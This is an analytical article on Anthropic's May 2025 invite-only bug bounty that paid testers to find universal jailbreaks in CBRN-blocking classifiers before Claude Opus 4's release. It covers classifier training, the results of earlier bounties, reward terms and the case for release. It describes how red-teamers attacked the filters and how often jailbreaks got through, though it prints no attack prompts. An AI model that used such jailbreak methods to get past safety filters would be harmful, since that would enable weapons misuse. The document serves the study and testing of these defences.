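# Anthropic's May 2025 bug bounty for the safeguards released with Claude Opus 4

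## What Anthropic had promised and tested before May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, ran a short, invite-only bug bounty on filters it had not yet released. Researchers tried to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the filters in place, to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for rewards of up to $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The round ended on 18 May. On 22 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, a separate programme (the continuing bounty) began testing the filters on the new model.

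Anthropic had twice offered outsiders money to break earlier versions of these filters, and had made two public promises that suggested it would do so.

### Bug bounties and jailbreaks

A bug bounty, a common practice in cybersecurity, is an offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in a system. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, bounties turn up bugs that a company's own staff missed and give hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Many companies hire a platform to handle applications and payments, and Anthropic uses HackerOne.

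The relevant flaw is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works consistently across many forbidden questions, in effect turning a guarded model into an unguarded one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to worry about universal jailbreaks in particular. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker needs help with nearly all of them. Someone without training can't check the answers, so the method has to be reliable. The answers also have to be detailed, because general knowledge is already easy to find.

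Jailbreaks are awkward to run a bounty on. An ordinary security bug is usually a mistake in code that an engineer can reproduce, locate and patch, then confirm the fix. A model's refusals come from training, so engineers can't trace a jailbreak to a faulty line of code. The same prompt may also work on one try and fail on the next. An answer can be partly helpful, so somebody has to decide how much detail counts as a breach. A filter strict enough to stop one more attack will probably also block a few more harmless questions from chemistry students.

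Anthropic runs separate bug bounties for model safety and security vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2024) described two such private programmes on HackerOne in November 2024, and in July 2026 the company still listed separate programmes for its classifiers and for security. The security bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give an email address for reporting them instead. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in 2024 that other developers had mostly left jailbreaks out of their bounties too. He added that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent", which may be part of the reason, since a company that paid for every jailbreak could have to keep paying indefinitely. Anthropic chose to pay only for repeatable, wide-ranging jailbreaks.

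### The two promises

Anthropic's first promise was among the voluntary safety commitments from seven companies that the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. The privacy group EPIC's notice *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fourth commitment in the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is headed "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Under it, the companies agreed either to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to reward people for responsibly reporting weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

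The pledge was loose. It covered only models more powerful than the best of that summer, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and it didn't offer a reward, set a deadline or require companies to publish what testers found. The commitments also left open who would hold the companies accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report. Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website by early March 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them.

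The second promise was Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for the models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to help an attacker much in practice. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

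In October 2024 Anthropic changed the scheme so that each level refers to a set of safeguards rather than a kind of model. A model that reaches a "capability threshold" needs the next set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 31 March, set the weapons threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Once a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic must move from the ASL-2 to the ASL-3 standards.

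The same revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 15 October 2024, made the bounty a requirement. A year earlier, ASL-2 had required only clear ways for users to report dangerous outputs. The new version also required "a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks". Anthropic kept that wording in March 2025 and in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 14 May 2025, the version in force when the May 2025 round closed. A bounty of this kind was therefore already required for every Claude model on sale before Anthropic had any model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic had announced such a bounty two months before the October revision, and the policy links to the announcement.

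The ASL-3 Deployment Standard is much more demanding. Anthropic must show that a released model is robust to persistent attempts at misuse. One of the standard's seven criteria is that red-teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic deliberately set no number of hours or pass mark for this testing, reasoning that the right bar depends on how well it can monitor for jailbreaks and how quickly it can respond, which is covered by a separate criterion called rapid remediation. Having a bounty could be enough to satisfy the ASL-2 line, but its results would matter for ASL-3.

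Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists bug bounties among the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic plans to maintain or improve.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content. Sharma and colleagues describe how Anthropic builds them.

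Training the filters starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what is allowed and what is not. Anthropic's blog post on the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The rules about harmless content matter as much as those about harmful content, because they keep the filters from refusing everything that sounds like chemistry. When a new threat comes up, the researchers can edit the rules and retrain the filters.

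Next, a language model that has not been trained to refuse writes a large number of questions covering every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks. Finally, they add harmless material from contractors to give the filters plenty of examples of what they should let through.

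Training on this material produces two filters. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears, and after each token (a word or a piece of one) it estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. The output classifier learns to do this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

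where *y* is 1 if the full answer, *T* tokens long, is harmful and 0 if it is not, and the probability *p* is the classifier's guess after seeing only the first *T′* tokens. Each term in the sum is a penalty (binary cross-entropy) that grows as the guess moves away from the truth. Because the penalties apply at every token, the classifier does best by recognising a harmful answer early. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues include to regularise the training. Judging each token as it comes lets Claude go on showing its answer while it writes, where a filter that waited for the end would make every user wait too.

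The two classifiers together protect better than safety training or the input classifier alone. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the queries from their first bounty against several set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and about 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, have since described a successor that adds probes of the model's internal activations.

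### The bounty announced in August 2024

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against a safety system it had not yet deployed. The announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, tied the offer to the White House commitments and to a code of conduct agreed through the G7.

About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype filters. Each participant had the same ten forbidden questions and a description of how the system worked, and the reward grew with the number of questions they got the model to answer.

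To grade the reports, the researchers collected answers to the ten questions from a model with no safeguards and turned them into checklists of key facts. A second model then scored each submitted answer against the checklist. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, feedback that a real attacker would not get.

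None of the 113 reports cleared all ten questions, and nine cleared more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no single report cleared more than five, and the best tester's reports combined cleared six. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about hours worked.

One report did look like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a software error that let a little text through after the output classifier had flagged it. This was an ordinary security bug of the kind described above, which engineers could trace to the code. Sharma and colleagues took it as a reason to test the surrounding software as well as the classifiers.

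The result could overstate or understate how well the safeguards worked. The figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the cautious end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It relies partly on hours that testers reported themselves, so it may still be too high. Testers also had little reason to keep improving an answer once it reached the half-detail mark and earned a payment. However, Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some high-scoring answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

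Sharma and colleagues also tried to translate the scores into real-world risk. They assumed that an attacker working through a scientific process had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, in line with the best tester. At those odds, the attacker would get detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process about 0.6% of the time. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which they surely aren't, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration.

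The prototype's biggest problem was that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that much blocks many jailbreaks, but it also makes a product impossible to sell. The prototype was also expensive to run. Anthropic therefore built a leaner version, aimed at chemical weapons and based on a smaller model, and ran an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Anthropic reported that the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. These results made the filters look practical, but the test used only scripted attacks, and human attackers adapt their methods.

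### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demo in which anyone could try to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize money at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

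Nobody finished the challenge in the first five days. Four entrants finished on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two who had missed the advertised ones. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists one team with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two that used several separate jailbreaks. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova found the universal one as a team. Anthropic called the second borderline because its finder had to give the model parts of the final answer and rework the method for some of the other questions.

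The number of people who took part is uncertain. HackerOne gives 339 participants. Anthropic's text also mentions 339 "jailbreakers", but its chart of the results gives 339 as the number of users who passed the first question. Anthropic probably counted only people who got that far. If so, more than 339 people tried, and the share who finished was below the 1.2% calculated from that number. Anthropic reported roughly 3,700 hours of total effort and more than 300,000 chat interactions.

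The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic worked out that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. It fixed the errors during its analysis and re-graded the submissions of the two users who had stopped one level short.

Participants in the public test in February found a universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, while invited testers in 2024 had found none in a similar or larger amount of time. The two tests are only roughly comparable, since the questions, rules and participants had all changed. But the February test was more realistic in one respect, because the 2024 filter refused 44% of traffic, which made it a poor guide to how a usable filter would hold up.

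Anthropic argued that the demo was easier to beat than a live service would be. Entrants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in live use it could watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers once it found a weakness. Both points are fair, but the second helps only if Anthropic notices the attack. The February system had lasted five days without repairs, so protection after release would depend a good deal on how quickly the company could find and fix a jailbreak.

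## The terms of the May 2025 round

Three months after the public challenge, Anthropic went back to testing by invitation for the May 2025 round, again with HackerOne as its partner.

### Dates and entry

Anthropic announced the round on Wednesday 14 May 2025 and closed it on Sunday 18 May. The opening date comes from the company's post on X, which TestingCatalog's *New Claude Neptune model undergoes red team review at Anthropic* (2025) reproduces. When Anthropic (2025) opened applications to newcomers, it had already "kicked off" the round with researchers from the 2024 programme. It did not say when the earlier group began, but on 13 May people on X were already discussing Neptune, a codename that TestingCatalog connected with the tests.

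A newcomer who applied on the first day had at most five days to get an invitation, learn the rules and find a jailbreak. The four entrants who finished the February challenge took 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33, according to the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), in which Anthropic argued that its new protections were good enough. Matching that average in five days would have meant working ten hours a day, even with no wait for an invitation. The wait had been long in 2024, when applications closed on 16 August and Anthropic planned to contact successful applicants in the autumn. Most of the serious testing before 18 May 2025 therefore probably came from the 2024 researchers. The call for applications may have been more useful to the continuing bounty, which also accepted applications.

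Applicants had to be experienced red-teamers or have a record of finding jailbreaks in language models. Anthropic said it kept the round invite-only so it could give timely feedback on submissions. It had given much the same reason in 2024, when it also said it planned to open the programme more widely later.

Feedback matters a lot because testers use it to refine their attacks. Anthropic found that even the people who got through the sixth question of the February challenge needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. A company that has to verify reports before paying for them can't give everyone that much feedback. But a closed list leaves out attackers whom nobody thought to invite, and the universal jailbreak in February came from an event that anyone could enter.

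### The filters and the model

The unreleased filters were an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic had built to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. To prepare for the release of its next top model, Anthropic ran them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already released with the weaker ASL-2 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold not to need stronger ones. However, the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and after its launch Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on the next top model whether or not the company had shown that they were necessary.

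Anthropic's announcement named Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model being tested. At the time, TestingCatalog took Neptune for an unreleased Claude model and wrote that testers were probing its resistance to jailbreaks, though it added that the underlying model was still unclear.

Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with later ones on Claude Opus 4. They argued that the difference between the models should not matter much, because the strength of the filters mostly determines how well the whole system resists attacks. This is reasonable when judging whether an attack gets past the filters, but it is less reassuring about what the attacker gets afterwards, because a jailbreak that produces vague answers from an older model might produce more useful ones from a stronger model.

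### What counted as a universal jailbreak

Anthropic asked for jailbreaks that worked consistently across many topics and that someone could use for CBRN misuse. The stated scope was narrower than in the 2024 announcement, which had also named cybersecurity, but wider than the protection that customers got on 22 May. The first filters on Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, as Anthropic noted when it released them, and the company was still considering whether to add other CBRN threats.

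The May questions may also have been narrower than the announcement, and mostly or entirely about biology. Anthropic called the filters in the round its "ASL-3 real-time classifiers", nearly the same name it used for the biology-only filters on Claude Opus 4, and it drew the test questions from its own threat model. If so, a "universal" jailbreak in this round meant one that worked across many questions about biological weapons, and the round tested little or nothing about chemical, nuclear or radiological ones.

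Anthropic said it had not designed its ASL-3 measures to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, although they often do. The experts it consulted saw most of the risk in long projects, which Anthropic expected would take an attacker dozens of questions over weeks or months.

For the same reason, Anthropic was less concerned about jailbreaks that work but badly degrade the model's answers. Many jailbreaks do this, because following a convoluted prompt leaves the model less capacity for the actual question. Anthropic thought these were unlikely to help an attacker much, and said it wanted the bounty to find "highly-effective" universal jailbreaks.

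Anthropic did not announce how many questions a jailbreak had to answer. Cunningham and colleagues give the rules for a series of Anthropic's bounties without naming the May round, but the series very likely includes it, because one of the systems in the series guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the lowest top reward was $25,000. Participants in these bounties tried to get answers to eight questions, and each answer had to reach the same half-detail mark as in 2024. The researchers classed an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it passed on more than five questions. Participants used Anthropic's API and reported how long each jailbreak took to develop.

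### The reward scale

Anthropic announced rewards of "up to $25,000" for verified universal jailbreaks. In its safeguards report later that month, it gave a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with more money for jailbreaks that were of higher quality or worked on more questions. Anthropic did not explain the higher maximum, but the report came out as the continuing bounty began, so the $26,000 figure may belong to that programme. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), an article for TIME, mentions only one award, of $25,000, the announced maximum.

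Anthropic probably also paid for jailbreaks that worked on only a few of the questions and fell short of the announced goal. The low end of the range, $1,500, is hard to explain as the reward for a jailbreak that unlocks everything. According to Cunningham and colleagues, payments in the later bounties grew with the number of questions answered, as in 2024, and Anthropic eventually cut the rewards for less universal attacks.

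There is a sensible case for paying for partial success, because answering the last few questions can take a lot of extra work. According to Anthropic, entrants in February who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. If only complete success paid, a tester with a promising but unfinished method might abandon it without reporting it, and Anthropic would miss a weakness that somebody else could develop further. The drawback is that testers can collect several small payments instead of working towards the one result Anthropic most wants to know about.

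To show that the reward was worth a skilled person's time, Anthropic calculated that if a good universal jailbreak takes about 50 hours to find, $26,000 comes to $520 an hour. The announced maximum of $25,000 would come to $500 an hour.

The sum is correct, but it describes someone who succeeds and gets the top reward. The 50 hours is the average for the four people who finished in February, so it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. A tester who is deciding whether to start has to allow for the chance *p* of winning:

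$$\text{expected pay per hour} = \frac{p \times \$26{,}000}{50}$$

The following figures are only an illustration, and they assume that anyone who fails also works for 50 hours and earns nothing.

| Chance of the top reward | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | $520 |
| 50% | $260 |
| 10% | $52 |
| 1.2% (4 in 339) | about $6 |

The last row uses the February numbers and is too pessimistic, because most of those 339 people surely gave up long before 50 hours. Dividing the total payout by the total hours avoids this problem. For February, $55,000 over roughly 3,700 hours is about $15 an hour. Even if each of the four finishers had earned $26,000, the average would have been only about $28 an hour. The same calculation for the 2024 programme gives about $20 an hour, using the mean estimate of hours.

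The May testers may have done better than this, because many had practised on an earlier version of the filters and the partial rewards would have raised the average. Still, $520 an hour is a winner's pay, and most entrants should expect far less.

Anthropic wanted the bounty to draw in jailbreaks that people might otherwise sell or keep to themselves, and to give testers a reason to keep attacking the filters. The hourly figure is not much use for judging the reward on either count. Someone who already has a working jailbreak has put in the hours and will compare $26,000 with what another buyer would pay, while someone who has not started will consider the chance of success.

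Anthropic said it would check whether it was paying enough by looking for black markets in jailbreaks, comparing prices there with its own rewards, and tracking the number of active testers. If jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, or too few people took part, it might raise the rewards or recruit more widely, but it did not commit to either. It committed to an investigation and "appropriate corrective action" within 30 days if it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards.

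### Terms that Anthropic did not publish

Invited researchers received detailed instructions, but Anthropic never published them for this round. The public does not know the test questions, how many of them a jailbreak had to get answered to count as universal, or the reward steps between $1,500 and the maximum. Anthropic also did not say how it measured a jailbreak's "quality", how many people it would invite, how quickly it promised to respond, or what participants could say about their work afterwards.

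It is also unclear from the public terms whether two people who reported the same method would both be paid. In 2024 Anthropic offered the reward for "novel" universal jailbreaks, while in May 2025 it asked for "verified" ones. Whether duplicates counted could greatly affect the odds of being paid for a tester competing with veterans who had started earlier.

Anthropic had good reason to keep the questions private. They would show which weapons and steps worried it most, and it withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. The reason for withholding the pay scale and the pass mark is less clear. Without them, outsiders can't tell how difficult it was to win, so a low number of winners is hard to interpret.

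### The changeover on 22 May

On 22 May, the day it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic updated the announcement to say that participants in the round would move to the continuing bounty. The new programme was also invite-only and still accepted applications. Its scope was more open-ended, since Anthropic said it might use the programme to test other safety systems it developed later.

In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described the same change a little differently, calling the May round a "pre-launch version" that would "convert" to an ongoing bounty. Both descriptions are fair, because the participants carried over but now had a different model to attack, and customers were using the filters. A jailbreak reported after 22 May is therefore evidence about the continuing bounty, even if the person who reported it had also taken part in the May round.

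The update also allowed people without an invitation to report universal jailbreaks that they found on public platforms such as social media, provided that the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. This condition matched the filters' scope more closely than the bounty's CBRN wording did. Accepting these reports also addressed the danger that Anthropic considered most important, which was that an attacker might find a working universal jailbreak online.

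The reporting form is on Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Anthropic asks for universal jailbreaks that the sender has "identified", which could include ones the sender discovered or saw online. It thanks people for their help but mentions no reward there.

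## What the round found and how it was used in the case for release

The public knows of one universal jailbreak from the May 2025 round. On 22 May, an Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the bounty had turned up one, that the company had patched it, and that the researcher who found it had received $25,000, as Perrigo reported. The continuing bounty started only that day, so the jailbreak almost certainly came from the May round. If so, it got past the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not those on Claude Opus 4.

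Anthropic gave no results when it updated the round's announcement the same day. In its longer reports, it grouped the bounty with its other red-teaming and wrote that together they had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". It did not say how many of these came from the bounty. It was also slightly more cautious about repairs than the spokesperson, writing that it had "identified effective remediations" for these weaknesses, which does not necessarily mean that it had put them all in place.

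Anthropic has not named the finder or said how many people entered, how many reports they sent or how much it paid in total. It is also unclear whether the discovery came during the five public days, because the researchers from 2024 had started before applications opened. The patch was ready within four days of the round's end, but outsiders cannot tell how long the repair took, because Anthropic may have received the report before the round ended.

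Later figures suggest that the filters were weaker than a single find implies. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an input-and-output filter system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four of the 13 jailbreaks got answers to all eight test questions at the half-detail mark, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on these four. The researchers do not say when this testing took place. If most of it was in the May round, Anthropic may have used a stricter definition of "universal" when it spoke to TIME, or confirmed more reports afterwards. It may also have run further tests on the same set-up. In any case, 27 hours is about half the average for the four people who finished the February challenge.

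### Why Claude Opus 4 got the stronger protections

Anthropic used ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model did. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), one internal team measured the model's capabilities, a second team criticised the first team's findings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the RSP, made the final decision.

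Much of the concern came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous planning task. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had judged that the risk would stay acceptable up to 2.8 times and that five times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but close enough to concern Anthropic. The upper threshold was impossible to reach in this trial because five times 25% is more than 100%. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, raised scores to 1.70 times the control group's and stayed at ASL-2.

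The other tests gave mixed results. On one of two long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model needs ASL-3. On the other it scored 0.72, which called for more testing. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 27 that would have worried Anthropic, and every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical mistake. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) ask whether tests of this kind measure an amateur's real chances of making a weapon. Anthropic itself regards written plans as a much weaker guide to those chances than real-world attempts, which also require laboratory skill and materials.

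Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company was not claiming to know the model was dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was safe enough.

According to Anthropic's summary, the RSP requires the higher standard both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The second condition applied to Claude Opus 4, so the choice to use the higher standard was less optional than the word "precaution" suggests. Anthropic could have delayed the release until the tests were finished, but to release the model in May, it needed a case that its ASL-3 safeguards worked.

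### What the bounty counted towards

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard has seven criteria, and Anthropic listed the bounty as a relevant measure under four of them.

| Criterion | What the bounty was meant to contribute |
|---|---|
| Defence in depth | A way to learn of jailbreaks that get past the filters |
| Red-teaming | Attacks by skilled outsiders, before and after release |
| Monitoring | A regular signal of how well the filters are holding up |
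| Third-party environments | Findings that apply wherever a customer uses Claude, including on a partner's systems |

Most of these describe what a bounty would do after release. Anthropic also planned to run its offline monitoring, a slower and more powerful check on past traffic, on the bounty's systems. Because Anthropic would know that the participants were trying to break the filters, it could see how many of them the monitoring caught. Findings from the continuing bounty would also show how quickly Anthropic could patch a jailbreak, although it did not list the bounty under rapid remediation.

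The May result could count for much only under the red-teaming criterion, where it posed a problem for Anthropic. That criterion requires tests to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and a tester had just found a way to get it. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the tester was an expert it had paid to try, and that the method no longer worked. But the second answer makes the case for release depend on Anthropic fixing jailbreaks quickly and learning of the next one before an attacker uses it.

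### Block rates and retraining

Anthropic supported the case with automated tests of the filters it was about to release. It checked whether the filters blocked either the prompt or the answer in several collections of biology questions and recorded attacks.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Material from an internal uplift trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks (10,000 examples) | 99.7% |
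| Successful attacks from an earlier bounty | 98.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that the major AI developers share | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The two low figures matter less than they seem to. Both sets exclude the most dangerous questions, so a filter aimed at a narrow class of material should let through many of the questions that remain.

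The third row is the most useful because it compares the older filters with the new ones. Anthropic took attacks that outsiders had made against an early version of the filters and kept those that had reached the half-detail mark. The older filters, for which no one had found a universal jailbreak in the 2024 programme, blocked 93.1% of these attacks. The new ones blocked 98.3%, so the share getting through fell about fourfold, from 6.9% to 1.7%.

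That is a real gain against old attacks but weaker evidence about new ones, because a recorded attack can't adapt to a new filter as a person can, and as the finder in May evidently did. The comparison would also overstate how well the new filters work if Anthropic had trained them on these attacks, and it did not say whether it had. It did warn that the filters in its live service might be easier to break than those in the February challenge, because they were smaller models with a lower target for false alarms.

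A second test examined whether retraining could repair the filter. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 programme into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote many variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and the researchers retrained the filter on these variations. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

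Splitting the prompts by date was sensible because it mimics how a company learns from last month's attacks and then faces this month's. However, both halves came from the same programme, in which people attacked the same ten questions and refined their own methods as they went, so many of the later attacks were probably very similar to earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledged that retraining helps less against unfamiliar attacks and that some will need new kinds of defence, which it expected to take weeks or months.

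Retraining also made the filter flag more harmless questions. On test sets such as graduate-level biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably lower the rate. If it did not, repeated quick fixes could gradually make Claude less useful to biologists, who already had the most to lose from these filters.

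### How much a jailbreak helps an attacker

Anthropic also argued that an attacker who got past the filters would get worse answers. Results from the February challenge partly support this. On seven of the eight questions, successful jailbreaks scored on average between 59% and 75% of an unguarded model's score for detail. On the other question, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, with 4.8 points against 4.4. As in 2024, entrants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

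Some jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy much more than others. When Cunningham and colleagues later tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers thought attackers could probably find methods that reduced accuracy even less.

Anthropic ran another uplift trial to measure how much a model degraded by a jailbreak would help a novice. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and asked them to spend up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a known jailbreak for them. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans.

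The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the group with the jailbreak and the group with internet search.

Groups of eight can show only large effects. If individual scores in two such groups have a standard deviation of *s*, the gap between the averages counts as significant at the usual 5% level only when

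$$|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2| > 2.145 \times s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{8}} \approx 1.07\,s$$

so the averages have to differ by more than a full standard deviation. By the same reasoning, the true gap would have to be about one and a half standard deviations for a trial of this size to detect it four times out of five. The jailbreak could have given the novices moderate help without the trial showing it. The better-supported finding is the other one, that the jailbroken model was clearly less useful than the unguarded one.

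Anthropic also gave the jailbreak group three days and the others two, because of technical trouble with the models and the tool. The extra day should have helped that group, which makes its poor result more convincing, but the group may have lost as much time to the trouble as the extra day added. Anthropic said it had confirmed that participants could get virology answers through the tool.

Anthropic described the method used in the trial only as a recently discovered jailbreak by an expert red-teamer. It did not say that the method came from the bounty, so the trial may not have tested the bounty's $25,000 find. Anthropic also called the results preliminary and warned against assuming that they apply to all jailbreaks.

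### The forecast

Based on this evidence, Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or roughly 36 to 73 days a year. By "publicly available" it meant that someone could find them with a simple internet search.

Anthropic gave reasons for the estimate but no calculation. It argued that such jailbreaks were hard to find, that few people would want to look for them because the filters blocked so little, and that it could notice and repair them quickly. The relationship between the last two parts is simple, as long as the jailbreaks don't overlap:

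$$\text{share of days exposed} \approx \frac{\text{days from publication to repair}}{\text{days from one public jailbreak to the next}}$$

The forecast would match a new public jailbreak every 50 to 100 days if each repair took ten days, the slow end of what Anthropic considered a quick response, or every 10 to 20 days if each took two. It therefore depends as much on how quickly jailbreaks are repaired as on how strong the filters are.

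One exposed day in ten may be acceptable if, as Anthropic assumed, an attacker needs steady help for weeks or months, but less so if they can save up dozens of questions and ask them all on the day a jailbreak appears. Anthropic admitted that it could not say with confidence how likely this was. It left short bursts of help out of its main analysis, although it believed the filters reduced that risk too.

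The forecast does not cover private jailbreaks, but Anthropic also used the bounty in its argument about them. An attacker could use one for long only by finding or buying it well before bounty hunters and other testers found the same weakness, which Anthropic thought unlikely. That argument depends on having many active testers, and the number who took part is among the figures Anthropic kept private.

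### Objections to the case

In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted the standard's robustness requirement as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. Finding one universal jailbreak in the May round is compatible with having significant obstacles in place, but finding four or ten might have been too, and Anthropic did not say how many would have counted as failure.

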